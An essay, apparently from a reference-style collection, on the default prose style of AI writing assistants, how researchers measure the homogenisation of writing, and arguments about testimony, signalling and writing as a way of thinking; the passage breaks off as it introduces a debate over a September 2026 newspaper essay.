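# Default AI prose, the convergence of writing styles, and the value of individual expression

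## What default model prose is and how sameness is measured

An AI writing assistant is a program that produces or revises text on request. The best-known assistants, ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google, all run on large language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage and write by repeating such predictions. A person can ask an assistant to write a complete draft, rewrite a rough one, check the grammar of a finished letter, or only suggest ideas for something the person then writes alone. The person chooses much more of the wording in some of these uses than in others, but arguments about AI and writing often fail to distinguish them.

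More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Writing made up 21.4% of requests from consumer accounts in September 2026, down from 34.1% in July 2024, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which uses OpenAI's published spreadsheets. The category includes personal messages, fiction, translation, summaries and the editing of text that the user supplies. Writing was the leading use in July 2024, but practical advice has since overtaken it. The number of writing requests may not have fallen, because the number of users grew considerably over the same period. The figures exclude business accounts. Writing is a more common use at work than outside it, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so its share across all accounts is probably higher.

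Polls give a better idea of how much writing people hand over to AI. Most who use it say they do so for ideas or to revise sentences, and few say they send its text unedited. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,147 US adult citizens about their writing, and 60% said they never used AI for it. Among those who did, half used it to generate ideas, 48% to revise particular sentences, and 35% to write parts of a document, while 18% had it write whole documents that they then edited and 8% sent such documents unedited. A year later, YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 51% never used it and 17% used it at least weekly, up from 12%. People are more resistant to using AI for some kinds of writing than for others. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from April, 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, and 52% had not and would not consider it.

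### The default style

A model's default style is how it writes when nobody has asked for a particular style. Suppose a woman writes to her local council: "They've moved the bus stop and now my mum has to cross Albert Road, which she can't do." She asks an AI assistant to improve the sentence, and it returns "The relocation of the bus stop has created significant challenges for elderly residents, highlighting the crucial need for safe, accessible, and inclusive infrastructure." Both versions are invented, but most of the changes involve features that researchers have counted in real texts.

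The mother, the road and the daughter's "my" are gone. So are the contractions, and the verb "moved" has become the noun "relocation". The first-person voice also disappeared when models edited essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compared model text with expert writing and with student reports from before such models existed. The students used more first-person pronouns, contractions and conversational words such as "well" and "anyway". The model text was denser with information than either the students' or the experts' writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that a model's paraphrases of scientific prose had fewer brackets and small grammatical words than the originals, but more commas and more words like "enhance" and "highlight".

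The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tracked four writing habits across English-language webpages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The figures are uses per 10,000 words, and the examples are invented.

| Habit | Example | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | The stop moved — and nobody asked us. | 5.8 | 11.2 |
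| Comma before the last item of a list | safe, accessible, and inclusive | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Favoured words | a pivotal moment for our vibrant street | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism | It's not just a bus stop, it's a lifeline. | 0.9 | 2.4 |

These rates cover human and machine pages together, so they describe the web and not any one model. A single instance proves little, because the list of favoured words includes not only "tapestry" and "delve" but also "key" and "significant", which careful people write every day. Bestvater and colleagues note that models are also more likely than people to list things in threes.

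A model asked for an essay without further instructions will also often add headings, bullet points and bold type. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for thousand-word essays on ten everyday topics, then asked again for flowing prose only. The added instruction removed nearly all the formatting, but several models kept using em dashes. Their frequency varied widely by maker. Without that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one person used them more often than any of these models.

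AI models therefore have several related default styles, and a well-known sign of AI writing can be missing from one of them or disappear when a company releases a new version. Most of the evidence concerns English, although more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write to it in another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Training favours typical answers because a model that learns to predict the next piece of text will produce probable continuations more often than rare ones (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*). Preference tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to produce answers that human or automated raters prefer, tends to reduce variety further.

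### Four meanings of homogenisation

Homogenisation means that texts by different people become more alike than they would have been without the model. Researchers and critics use the word for at least four changes, any of which can happen without the others.

All the texts may move in one direction without becoming more alike. If everyone in an office starts to polish emails with the same assistant, every email may become more formal while the differences in formality between colleagues stay as large as before. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) distinguishes three possible destinations for essays written with AI help: what the model would have written alone, a midpoint between the model and the student, or a new region that neither would have reached.

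The spread between texts may narrow. A formal colleague starts to write more casually and a casual one more formally, so readers find it harder to tell their emails apart. Most people who complain of sameness mean this change, which can occur even if the average email is as formal as before.

A person's writing may become less like their own earlier work. This change doesn't depend on what other writers do, so it can happen in a group whose writing remains as varied as ever. To detect it, a researcher needs a sample of the person's unassisted work. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected such samples in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, and they treat personal style as the language habits and occasional quirks that distinguish one person from others.

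Finally, ideas and wording can converge independently. Two essays can make the same argument from the same example without sharing a phrase, or reach opposite conclusions in the same corporate style. The review by Sourati and colleagues further separates the perspective a writer takes from the way the writer reasons.

All four require a comparison with what the same people would have written without the model, which nobody can observe. An experiment can approximate this by giving the model to some participants and withholding it from others. Studies of published writing usually compare texts from before and after ChatGPT's release, so they also capture whatever else changed in those years. Researchers can also compare today's users with non-users, but Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw research on this subject at the University of Southern California, argues in Axios' *AI is changing how we write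 and speak* that people who avoid the tools are starting to write like them anyway. If Dehghani is right, the non-users' writing has changed too, and the measured difference will be too small.

### The measures

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. Suppose five people each write an essay, and a program scores the essays 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for complexity. The mean is 5, the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, and the variance is the average of those distances, 4. The five then run their essays through an assistant, and the new scores are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is now 7, the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the variance is 2. The essays have become more complex on average, and their complexity varies less.

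The mean and the variance can also change separately. Scores of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 would raise the mean to 7 but keep the variance at 4, while scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would leave the mean at 5 and reduce the variance to 2. The variance doesn't depend on which writer received which score. If the five essays kept their order, the plainest writer moved by three points and the most elaborate by one, but the variance would be the same if those two writers had swapped their new scores.

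When only some writers in a community use a model, the community can look more varied while the users grow more alike. If only the writers who scored 6 and 8 use the assistant, and they move to 8 and 9, the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1. But the group's scores are now 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and the variance has risen from 4 to about 6.6.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, apply the idea at scale. They give each text a single score combining features of linguistic complexity, then track the score's monthly variance in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. They also have models polish texts people wrote before ChatGPT, and compare the variance before and after with Levene's test, a standard check on whether two sets of numbers differ in spread.

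A single score leaves out much of a text's style. Two essays can be equally complex and have nothing else in common, and a group of writers could converge on the same stock phrases without any change in complexity. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers more by adding up the variances of 67 linguistic features, but a narrowing in one feature can cancel a widening in another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reports two components of informality, self-mention and passive voice, separately because researchers do not agree on what informality consists of. This makes it harder to give one headline figure, but readers can see which habit has changed.

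Lexical diversity is the range of different words in a text or collection. The simplest measure divides the number of distinct words by the total number, so "the cat sat on the mat" scores five sixths. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted words in two collections of about eight million words each. The human collection contained 122,758 distinct words and the model collection 46,260. A fair comparison needs collections of similar size, because longer texts repeat more of their words and so score lower. Misspellings and unusual names also count as distinct words, and may account for part of such a gap. The ratio for a single text is also a poor guide to differences between writers, because two identical texts can both score high.

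For individual manner, researchers turn to style embeddings. A style embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by the same author lie close together whatever their subject. The program that computes it learns from many texts of known authorship, drawing those by one author together and pushing those by different authors apart. To compare two lists, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how nearly the arrows point the same way:

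cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 divided by 25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Baumler and colleagues use the method to compare a machine draft, before and after a person edits it, with that person's unassisted writing and with model text. Both comparisons are necessary because an edited text can move closer to its author's writing without moving equally far from model text. The researchers also compare different people's texts with each other, and a high average similarity means the group is homogeneous.

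The weakness of style embeddings is that people can't interpret them. A reader can't tell from a similarity score of 0.8 whether the semicolons or the jokes changed. The score may also differ from the writer's own judgment. Participants in that study often felt that an edited draft represented their style even though the measurements still detected traces of the model. It isn't obvious which to trust, because a writer may overlook a habit that strangers would notice, and the score may depend on habits that no reader cares about.

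Semantic similarity applies the same arithmetic to embeddings of content. Sourati and colleagues compute it between each original and its polished version to check that the models kept the meaning while changing the style, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. A high score doesn't guarantee that every detail survives. In one of their sample passages, a prisoner struggles against leather straps in a wooden chair. A model asked to make the passage concise kept the straps, the chair and the struggle but dropped the leather and the wood. Whether that counts as the same meaning depends on whether the passage is a police statement or a short story. When researchers compare different writers to see whether their ideas have converged, a shared assignment raises every score, and essays for and against the same policy may score as similar because they discuss the same things.

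### The question in dispute

People disagree about what they lose, if anything, when a model supplies or reworks their words, and about whether the resulting sameness matters. One concern is that generic wording hides the mind a reader hoped to meet. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The LLM Style* discusses an essay by the editor Eve Fairbanks, who complains that model prose has "no underlying deliberative reasoning process, no train of thought". The blogger shares some of her frustration but doubts that such prose looks strange to people who do not work with text for a living. Another concern is that writers give up some of their thinking along with the words, because, as the linguist Emily Bender told Axios, people do part of their thinking while they write. Others defend the practice. In the online arguments about AI-assisted wedding vows that Baumler and colleagues describe, some people see no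 difference between adapting a machine's draft and adapting sample vows. Their reasoning extends to paraphrase and to help from a human editor. On this view, writers have always worked with other people's words, and what matters is whether they make the result their own.

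## The case that generic prose hides the writer's mind

Eve Fairbanks complained that model prose has no train of thought behind it. But readers have only the text, and if it is clear and accurate, they may not care how it was produced. The fullest argument that they should care is *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which TsviBT posted on the forum LessWrong. Testimony here means a statement that a person stands behind and can be questioned about.

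### The testimony argument

TsviBT argues that readers mainly want the thinking that produced a text, because the same beliefs and habits of reasoning will shape the writer's other work and decisions. A manager who reads a colleague's memo on why one supplier failed also learns how the colleague would judge the next supplier, but only if the reasoning in the memo is the colleague's own.

TsviBT argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and how they should treat its author, depend on the process behind it. This is a reply to the objection that thoughts reach readers only through words, so identical texts must have the same effect on a reader and be worth the same, even if their writers think differently. Suppose two residents each write to the council, "Crossing Albert Road is dangerous for older people." One helps her mother across it every morning. The other has never seen the road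 and asked an AI assistant for objections to the new bus stop. An officer who wants to know where the danger lies should phone the first. If the officer can't tell which resident is which, she has to give both letters the same moderate weight, and the daughter's counts for less than it should.

Real texts are seldom identical, and a writer's words, sentence structure and emphasis show how they think about a subject, including the parts they haven't worked out. TsviBT would keep even a literally false sentence, because a reader who sees someone struggling to express a good idea may work out what they meant. In the earlier bus stop example, the council could tell from "my mum" that the daughter was writing about one person she knew, while anyone could have written the assistant's "elderly residents".

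A person who publishes a claim implies that they believe it for good reason and will explain it if asked. TsviBT wants people to stake some of their reputation on each assertion, so that others can keep track of who is reliable about what. Readers also need to trace claims to their source. In one of the essay's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, the two accusations come from the same source.

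According to TsviBT, model text offers none of this. Nobody holds the beliefs its sentences express, and nobody will answer for them or revise them after further thought. A model learns from millions of people's statements, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) distinguishes inheriting the products of testimony from having the standing of a witness. On that account, training should preserve the general patterns of a practice better than who said what and what evidence counted against it. In David's case, training would preserve the accusations but not their connection to Eve.

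Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion from theories of assertion. Many treat an assertion as a commitment, a view that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) traces to C. S. Peirce. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow (2025) draws on Robert Brandom's version, in which only a morally responsible agent can assert anything. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, its output can't give people reasons for belief the way a person's word can.

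TsviBT concludes that people shouldn't share model text as if someone had written it. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong's moderators later announced a site rule based on this argument. Authors must put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block, even if a person edited it afterwards.

### "Just give me the prompt"

TsviBT would rather read the prompt someone gave the model than the text it returned. If the text contains something surprising that the person hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something more interesting themselves, even as a rough stream of thoughts. And if the text contains nothing surprising, TsviBT sees no reason to publish it. In the bus stop example, the council would have learned more from the daughter's prompt than from the polished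 version.

Other people make the same request for different reasons. *Just posting some prompts* quotes Jacob Falkovich as accepting that models write well enough once someone has told them the whole argument and their personal connection to it. But by then that person has already written what readers want to see. Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that ChatGPT can write the essay around his own interests. He apparently objects only to receiving a version made for somebody else, not to model prose itself. A commenter in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* similarly points out that most readers can generate model text themselves, with prompts that suit them, whereas human writing is scarcer.

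The request makes less sense when the prompt is a long conversation. One of TsviBT's critics notes that a reader without that context couldn't get a model to reproduce the result. TsviBT's question about unsurprising text also often has an easy answer, since a tenant may learn something from a guide to tenancy deposits even if any housing lawyer would already know everything in it.

### Clear prose as evidence of thought

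Before AI assistants, a writer's confusion usually showed in the writing. Someone with half an idea about rent control would contradict themselves by the second page, or go vague when they had to explain how it worked. A reader who found a clear explanation could reasonably assume that its author had a clear idea. If the same person now asks a model to write up the half-idea, it still returns orderly paragraphs. It can add citations the person hasn't read and caveats about objections nobody has raised, so the text looks careful even if no one has thought the matter through.

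This affects how much effort readers are willing to make. According to a company document from Oxide Computers, which Johanna Larsson discusses in *The social contract of writing*, readers have always presumed that the writer worked harder than they did. A reader who struggled with a paragraph could assume that the writer at least understood it, and that made the struggle worthwhile. Larsson thinks a writer who uses a model breaks this agreement even when the content is correct. Martsinovich similarly argues in *It's rude to show AI output to people* that text no longer comes with the "proof-of-thought" it had when writing took longer than reading.

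Good prose was never a very safe sign of good thinking. Politicians gave fluent speeches with nothing in them long before 2022, and plenty of people understand a subject but write about it badly, especially in a second language. A model can help a chemist with good ideas and poor English explain those ideas clearly. Her readers benefit, but they can no longer use the clarity of her prose to distinguish her from a colleague who has no ideas.

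### Mental proof

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) offers a more general theory of what readers lose. A mental proof is an observable act that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind, such as what they know or intend. People need mental proofs most when they could profit from lying and have no reputation to lose, as when a stranger applies for a job. Old friends can usually just say what they mean.

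Some mental proofs work by costly signalling, an idea that Michael Spence introduced to economics in 1973. People act only when they expect to gain more than they lose, so an act that would leave a liar worse off is good evidence of honesty. Suppose a tailored letter is worth 3 to any job applicant because it improves the chance of an interview. The time and effort of writing it amount to a loss of 1 for an applicant who knows the firm and 5 for one who doesn't. Writing would leave the informed applicant 2 better off and the uninformed one 2 worse off, so only the informed applicant writes.

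| Situation | Gain if informed | Gain if uninformed | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model: costs of 1 and 5 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Only the informed |
| A model halves both costs | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | Both |
| A model cuts both costs to 0.2 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | Both |

If 20 of 100 applicants know the firm, the employer at first receives 20 letters, all from people who know it. Once writing a letter takes everyone 0.2 units of effort, all 100 applicants send one. Each letter then has a one-in-five chance of coming from someone who knows the firm, the same chance she would have guessed without reading it.

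In general, the letter separates the two groups only if its benefit lies between their costs:

cost to the informed < benefit < cost to the uninformed

A signal separates the two groups only if its benefit falls between their costs. If the costs are 1 and 5, a benefit of 3 works. If a language model halves the costs to 0.5 and 2.5, a benefit of 3 is too large, but a benefit of 2 works. Wojtowicz and DeDeo therefore expect a signal to keep some of its power when both costs are halved, although only a smaller benefit can depend on it. If both costs fall to 0.2, no benefit can separate the groups because there is no gap between the costs.

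Even if a letter takes everyone the same effort to write, it can also signal how much an applicant wants the job, because only those who want it enough will make the effort. Knowledge at Wharton describes the old cover letter in roughly this way, as hard enough to write that applicants might bother only for jobs that really suited them.

Other mental proofs show that a person knows something. Computer scientists have studied procedures for this, in which someone with the knowledge can always convince an examiner and someone without it almost never can. Live questions help, because the author of a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance. This supports TsviBT's demand that authors take follow-up questions, although online an author can paste in a model's answers to those too.

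A sincere apology has to prove both that the offender understands what they did and that they care enough about the relationship to have spent time thinking about it. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that obviously took no effort. Under this theory, the offender can still use a model for some things, such as spelling, because that leaves most of the effort to them.

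In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that a signal of this kind had weakened on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short jobs. They had a model score proposals for coding jobs from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers valued the tailoring, but general polish made no clear difference. Most applicants spent less than two minutes on a proposal, but those who spent longer tailored it better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

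After models spread, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15, and a high score no longer predicted a good result. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Yet the scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.63, up from 2.96. The scores measure fit to the job, so the style of the proposals may still have converged. But employers could still have told a tailored proposal from an untailored one, and they had largely stopped rewarding the difference. A kind of writing can therefore lose its value as evidence even if the texts don't become more alike.

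*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers 5.8 million bids on the same website in the months around the tool's launch in April 2023. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT, but the rest got less credit for their own work because others were using AI. Employers gave more weight to applicants' past reviews, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

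The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learned nothing from proposals, and the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often while the least able fifth were hired 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the launch, but employers can hire the wrong people without changing how many they hire. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the greatest harm to people without connections or recognised qualifications, such as a student in a poor country who could once have won a professor's attention with a thoughtful email. They also accept that signals can be wasteful and unfair, so people may sometimes be better off when one collapses, depending on what replaces it.

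### Endorsed and selected drafts

The testimony argument is strongest against someone who pastes in text they have barely read, and much weaker against an author who checks every line, corrects errors and signs the result. That author has put their reputation at risk and can answer questions, much like a politician with a human ghostwriter. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider how people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which count as assertions by the person on whose behalf the system produces them. Martsinovich, though hostile to AI text, does not object to people who have thought it through and adopted it as their own.

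TsviBT partly concedes the point, saying that the objection shrinks as the author changes more of the text. But checking a claim takes less thought than producing it, and neither signing a text nor reading it carefully without changing anything makes it truer. According to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), accepting responsibility for a claim is different from having grounds for it. An author may be willing to take the blame for a statistic without knowing where it came from.

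Readers also have to decide whether to believe an author who claims to have checked everything. The AI researcher Neel Nanda dictates drafts, has Gemini tidy them, and then edits them. In the discussion of LessWrong's new policy, he suggested that authors might declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and complained of new users who made such declarations above worthless posts. Careless authors can make the declaration as easily as careful ones. Even so, the moderators were happy with four of Nanda's posts. One moderator said the result was fine if an author could answer questions about any claim without discovering that they didn't believe it.

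An original draft is better evidence than a declaration. Another LessWrong author, Buck, published a post he had revised with Claude, and a commenter on TsviBT's essay wondered about the post's personal passages, including a memory of being online as a teenager. Buck then released his draft from before Claude's changes, and it contained both passages the commenter had picked out, word for word.

Some people don't edit but ask for many drafts and choose the best. Their choice reveals something about them. Choosing one of N equally likely drafts conveys log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing from 8 drafts conveys 3 bits, and choosing from 1,000 conveys about 10. If someone writing a page unaided makes just fifty choices between two equally likely words, they convey 50 bits. To convey as much by choosing among drafts, they would need about a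 quadrillion of them.

The comparison is a little unfair to selectors, because many word choices are habits that tell a reader nothing, while a single choice between drafts may settle which side of an argument to take. But a selector can choose only from what the model offers. If none of the drafts mentions the mother, the council won't hear about her. The person can add her by editing or by giving the model further instructions, but the information then comes from those additions. In line with this reasoning, Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* proposes that people must improve model text before posting it, unless they post it as a sample of what a model writes.

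There is some evidence that such editing helps. Most people who used Freelancer.com's tool sent its letters with little or no change, but Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing. When editing time was one standard deviation higher, the offer rate was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average rate for such letters. The editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have spent longer on applications for jobs that suited them.

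### Thoughts of the model's own

TsviBT's claim that no mind stands behind model text may be wrong. Commenters on the essay pointed out that GPT-5 could already write code, look things up and correct itself while working on a problem, which sounds like thinking. TsviBT replied that models lack the deeper processes by which people form new concepts, and had already limited the claim to 2025. But the essay also says that a model won't correct itself or gain new information, which was too strong even in 2025. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that a model may revise an answer several times before delivering it, but doesn't normally come back to correct a mistake a month after someone has published the text.

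Philosophers disagree about whether a model can assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find considerations on both sides and propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how assertion develops in people. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that present models can't assert, because asserting means taking part in a joint effort and they can't cooperate in the necessary way. Young children are a difficult case for that view, because some of them seem to make assertions before they can cooperate in this way.

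The rule against passing off model text as one's own doesn't depend on whether models think. LessWrong's moderators say it is enough that someone else produced the words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident, and the author rereads the text and finds that they aren't, the text has misrepresented them, even if a model sincerely believed it. If models do think, that is a reason to publish their text under their own names. One commenter on the policy proposed giving models accounts that could gain or lose standing like anyone else's. Readers could then learn how far to trust a particular model, but they still wouldn't know what the person who prompted it thinks.

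### Documents read for their facts

People read many documents without any interest in the author's mind. A commenter on TsviBT's essay compares two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless, even if no reader could tell.

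Most factual writing falls between these extremes. TsviBT replies that people can't easily check most of what they read, so they rely on someone's word for facts as well as opinions. A patient reading a leaflet about drug interactions doesn't care about the pharmacist's prose style, but does need a pharmacist to have checked the leaflet. A model could draft it without harm as long as a pharmacist checked it.

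The routine parts of a document may be the safest to hand over to a model. In field experiments with job applications, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that models improved cover letters mainly in their standardised sections, which influenced recruiters less. The improvement did not lead to more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using models placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

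Even technical documents contain some statements about what their author thinks. The programmer Willison (2026) himself writes everything on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses "I", but he lets models update the documentation for his code. He still edits that documentation to remove sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain". The code may well be easy to maintain, but the sentence gives a reason for his design that the model made up.

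## The case that writing is how a person thinks

When a model writes a text, readers lose evidence about the sender, and the sender may lose a chance to think. If people work out what they believe partly by writing it down, someone who asks a model for a draft skips some of that work, even if nobody else ever reads the result. Thomson (2026) says in *the process of writing* that many people repeat the usual slogan, "writing is thinking", without knowing where it came from, and traces it in part to a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes.

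### Writing as a way of learning

Four years earlier, the education researcher Janet Emig had argued more broadly, in "Writing as a Mode of Learning", that writing is unusually good for learning. Writers compose their own words and end up with a visible record of them, whereas listeners and readers take in someone else's words, and talkers leave no visible record. A writer can see each sentence as soon as it is down and come back to it the next day. Writing is also slower than talk, and writers have to spell out how one idea relates to the next because no listener is there to fill the gaps. Emig based this argument on the theories of psychologists such as Lev Vygotsky and reported no experiment of her own.

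Flower and Hayes asked people to say their thoughts aloud as they wrote. From the recordings, they described three processes: planning, in which a writer finds and organises ideas and sets goals for the text; translating, or putting the ideas into words; and reviewing. Writers switch between these processes throughout their work. Halfway through a sentence, a writer may notice that it doesn't follow from the one before, go back to change that one, and then abandon the point the paragraph was leading up to. If Flower and Hayes are right, a person who hands only the wording to an AI also loses chances to discover, while putting an idea into words, that the plan needs to change.

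Hayes later dropped planning and reviewing from his list of basic writing processes, a change he explains in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. In the newer model, a writer proposes an idea, turns it into language, transcribes it and evaluates the result. Making a written plan uses all four processes, so even making notes for an essay involves some of the work of writing it.

But a lot of writing doesn't change what its author thinks. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia called the simplest kind knowledge telling. A child writing about whales puts down each fact as it comes to mind, first that they are big, then that they live in the sea, and stops when nothing more comes. In knowledge transforming, which is more typical of experts, the writer checks whether each idea serves the purpose of the text and changes it if it doesn't. *Wissen-Wiedergeben* (Bereiter and Scardamalia, 1985) describes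 a study in which 151 students aged roughly 9 to 17 learned a new game, and some watched a video of people confused by poor instructions. The results fitted the knowledge-telling model, in which thinking about readers may keep a beginner writing for longer, or lead an older student to leave out unsuitable material, but otherwise has little influence on what they say.

The slogan is therefore much more plausible for some texts than for others. Someone who would only have listed what they already knew loses little understanding by letting a model write the list, but a student who always does this may never learn to do anything harder.

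### What a "because" can do

Suppose the woman who wrote to her council about the bus stop starts out thinking that the council should move it back. The thought seems complete until she writes, "The council should move the stop back because my mum has to cross Albert Road to reach it." Reading this, she realises that people who live on the other side had to cross the road before the move and now don't, so they have just as good a reason to want the stop left where it is. Her real objection is that her mother can't cross safely. She deletes the sentence and writes, "Albert Road needs a crossing by the bus stop, because wherever the stop is, somebody has to cross."

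She now wants something different from the council, and she worked out what it was by writing. Her sentence needed a reason, and the one she gave didn't support her claim. If she had given a model her first thought and asked for a letter, she would probably have received several good arguments for moving the stop back. A model asked to criticise the thought might have spotted the problem, but she would have had to suspect there was one before asking.

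Flower and Hayes would explain her discovery as problem-solving, in which the writer has to change the content to meet a goal. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, think this leaves out where the content comes from. The older models assume that people store ideas more or less ready-made and retrieve them, but Galbraith and Baaijen picture a person's understanding of a subject as a network of connections that is built up through experience and contains no sentences. A topic activates part of the network, and the writer produces the sentence that fits best. No single sentence can express everything the topic has activated. Once the writer has written down the main part, the network responds less strongly to that part and more strongly to whatever the sentence left out, so the next sentence is often a qualification or even a contradiction.

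Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate this with an invented student explaining why a balance beam tips. The student writes that more weight on one side makes it tip that way, and adds that this holds if the weights are in the same place. The student then sees that a weight nearer the centre might not tip the beam, and ends by wondering whether both weight and distance matter. A study of real students explaining simple science gives some support. A substantial minority of those whose explanations improved wrote down an explanation and rejected it at once, with no reasoning in between. Others improved by deliberately searching their memories or setting themselves goals. Galbraith and Baaijen themselves call the evidence circumstantial.

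They also describe a participant in their own research who was writing about whether dependence on the internet was a good thing. She spent several paragraphs working towards a conclusion, remembered an alcohol advertisement that told people to drink in moderation, and decided that people should enjoy the internet in moderation too. She made that her title and deleted the paragraphs that had led her there. Without those paragraphs she might not have had a conclusion to give a model, though someone who saw only the finished text might think a model could have saved her the trouble of writing them.

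### "The idea was mine"

People who publish AI-written prose often say they supplied the ideas. *Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) describes two cases from that year. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal, and Santiago Schnell, then provost of Dartmouth College, published one in the Washington Post about cheating with AI. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, scored both as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller said that he had of course used AI, but that he had rejected many of its suggestions and the message was his. Schnell said he developed the arguments, evaluated the evidence, determined the structure and decided what went into the final text.

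The essayist James O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, argues that this defence treats expression as clerical work done after the thinking. He says that what a person has before prompting a model is usually a "felt sense", a term the writing researcher Sondra Perl adapted from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin for a bodily awareness of a subject that comes before words. It is a hunch that there is something interesting to find. Thousands of texts could express the same hunch, and many would contradict each other. By writing, a person finds out which version they can defend, and sometimes that the hunch was two ideas stuck together or no idea at all. A model returns one version, and the person can't know whether they would have reached it themselves. O'Sullivan concludes that the claim "it was my idea" is flattering but worthless, because nobody can disprove it.

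Borretti (2026), in *Human Routers of Machine Words*, makes much the same argument with more contempt. He imagines a scanner that could read every thought in a brain. He thinks it would find a mess of memory, feeling and intuition rather than clear propositions ready to be written down, and that people refine this mess into ideas by writing.

O'Sullivan also answers the objection that people have always thought with tools. In a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has a failing memory and uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind. O'Sullivan replies that Otto's notebook contains what Otto has already thought about, whereas a model carries out the step from hunch to argument for its user. That is a fair description of someone who types one line and accepts the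 result. It is less accurate for someone who argues with a model for an hour and rejects four drafts, because that person also tests the hunch against sentences, even though the model wrote them.

If nobody can know what a person would have written unaided, O'Sullivan can't know that it would have been different. Some people also have more than a hunch when they start. For example, a lawyer who has argued a case in court could give a model a complete argument to write up.

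Dictation is the hardest example for O'Sullivan. Milton is thought to have dictated *Paradise Lost*, and Henry James dictated his late novels, yet nobody doubts that they were the authors. O'Sullivan answers that they still composed, heard and revised the sentences. James's sentences grew longer and more qualified after he began to dictate, which suggests to O'Sullivan that a change in how people compose changes what they think. This is a good reply, but in making it O'Sullivan concedes that a person can do the necessary thinking aloud. If so, what matters is finding the words, which people also do in conversation.

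### Cruz's case for conversation

Joe Cruz, chair of philosophy at Williams College, argued for talk in a New York Times essay in September 2026. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) quotes much of the essay to attack it in his blog post *Tuesday*.

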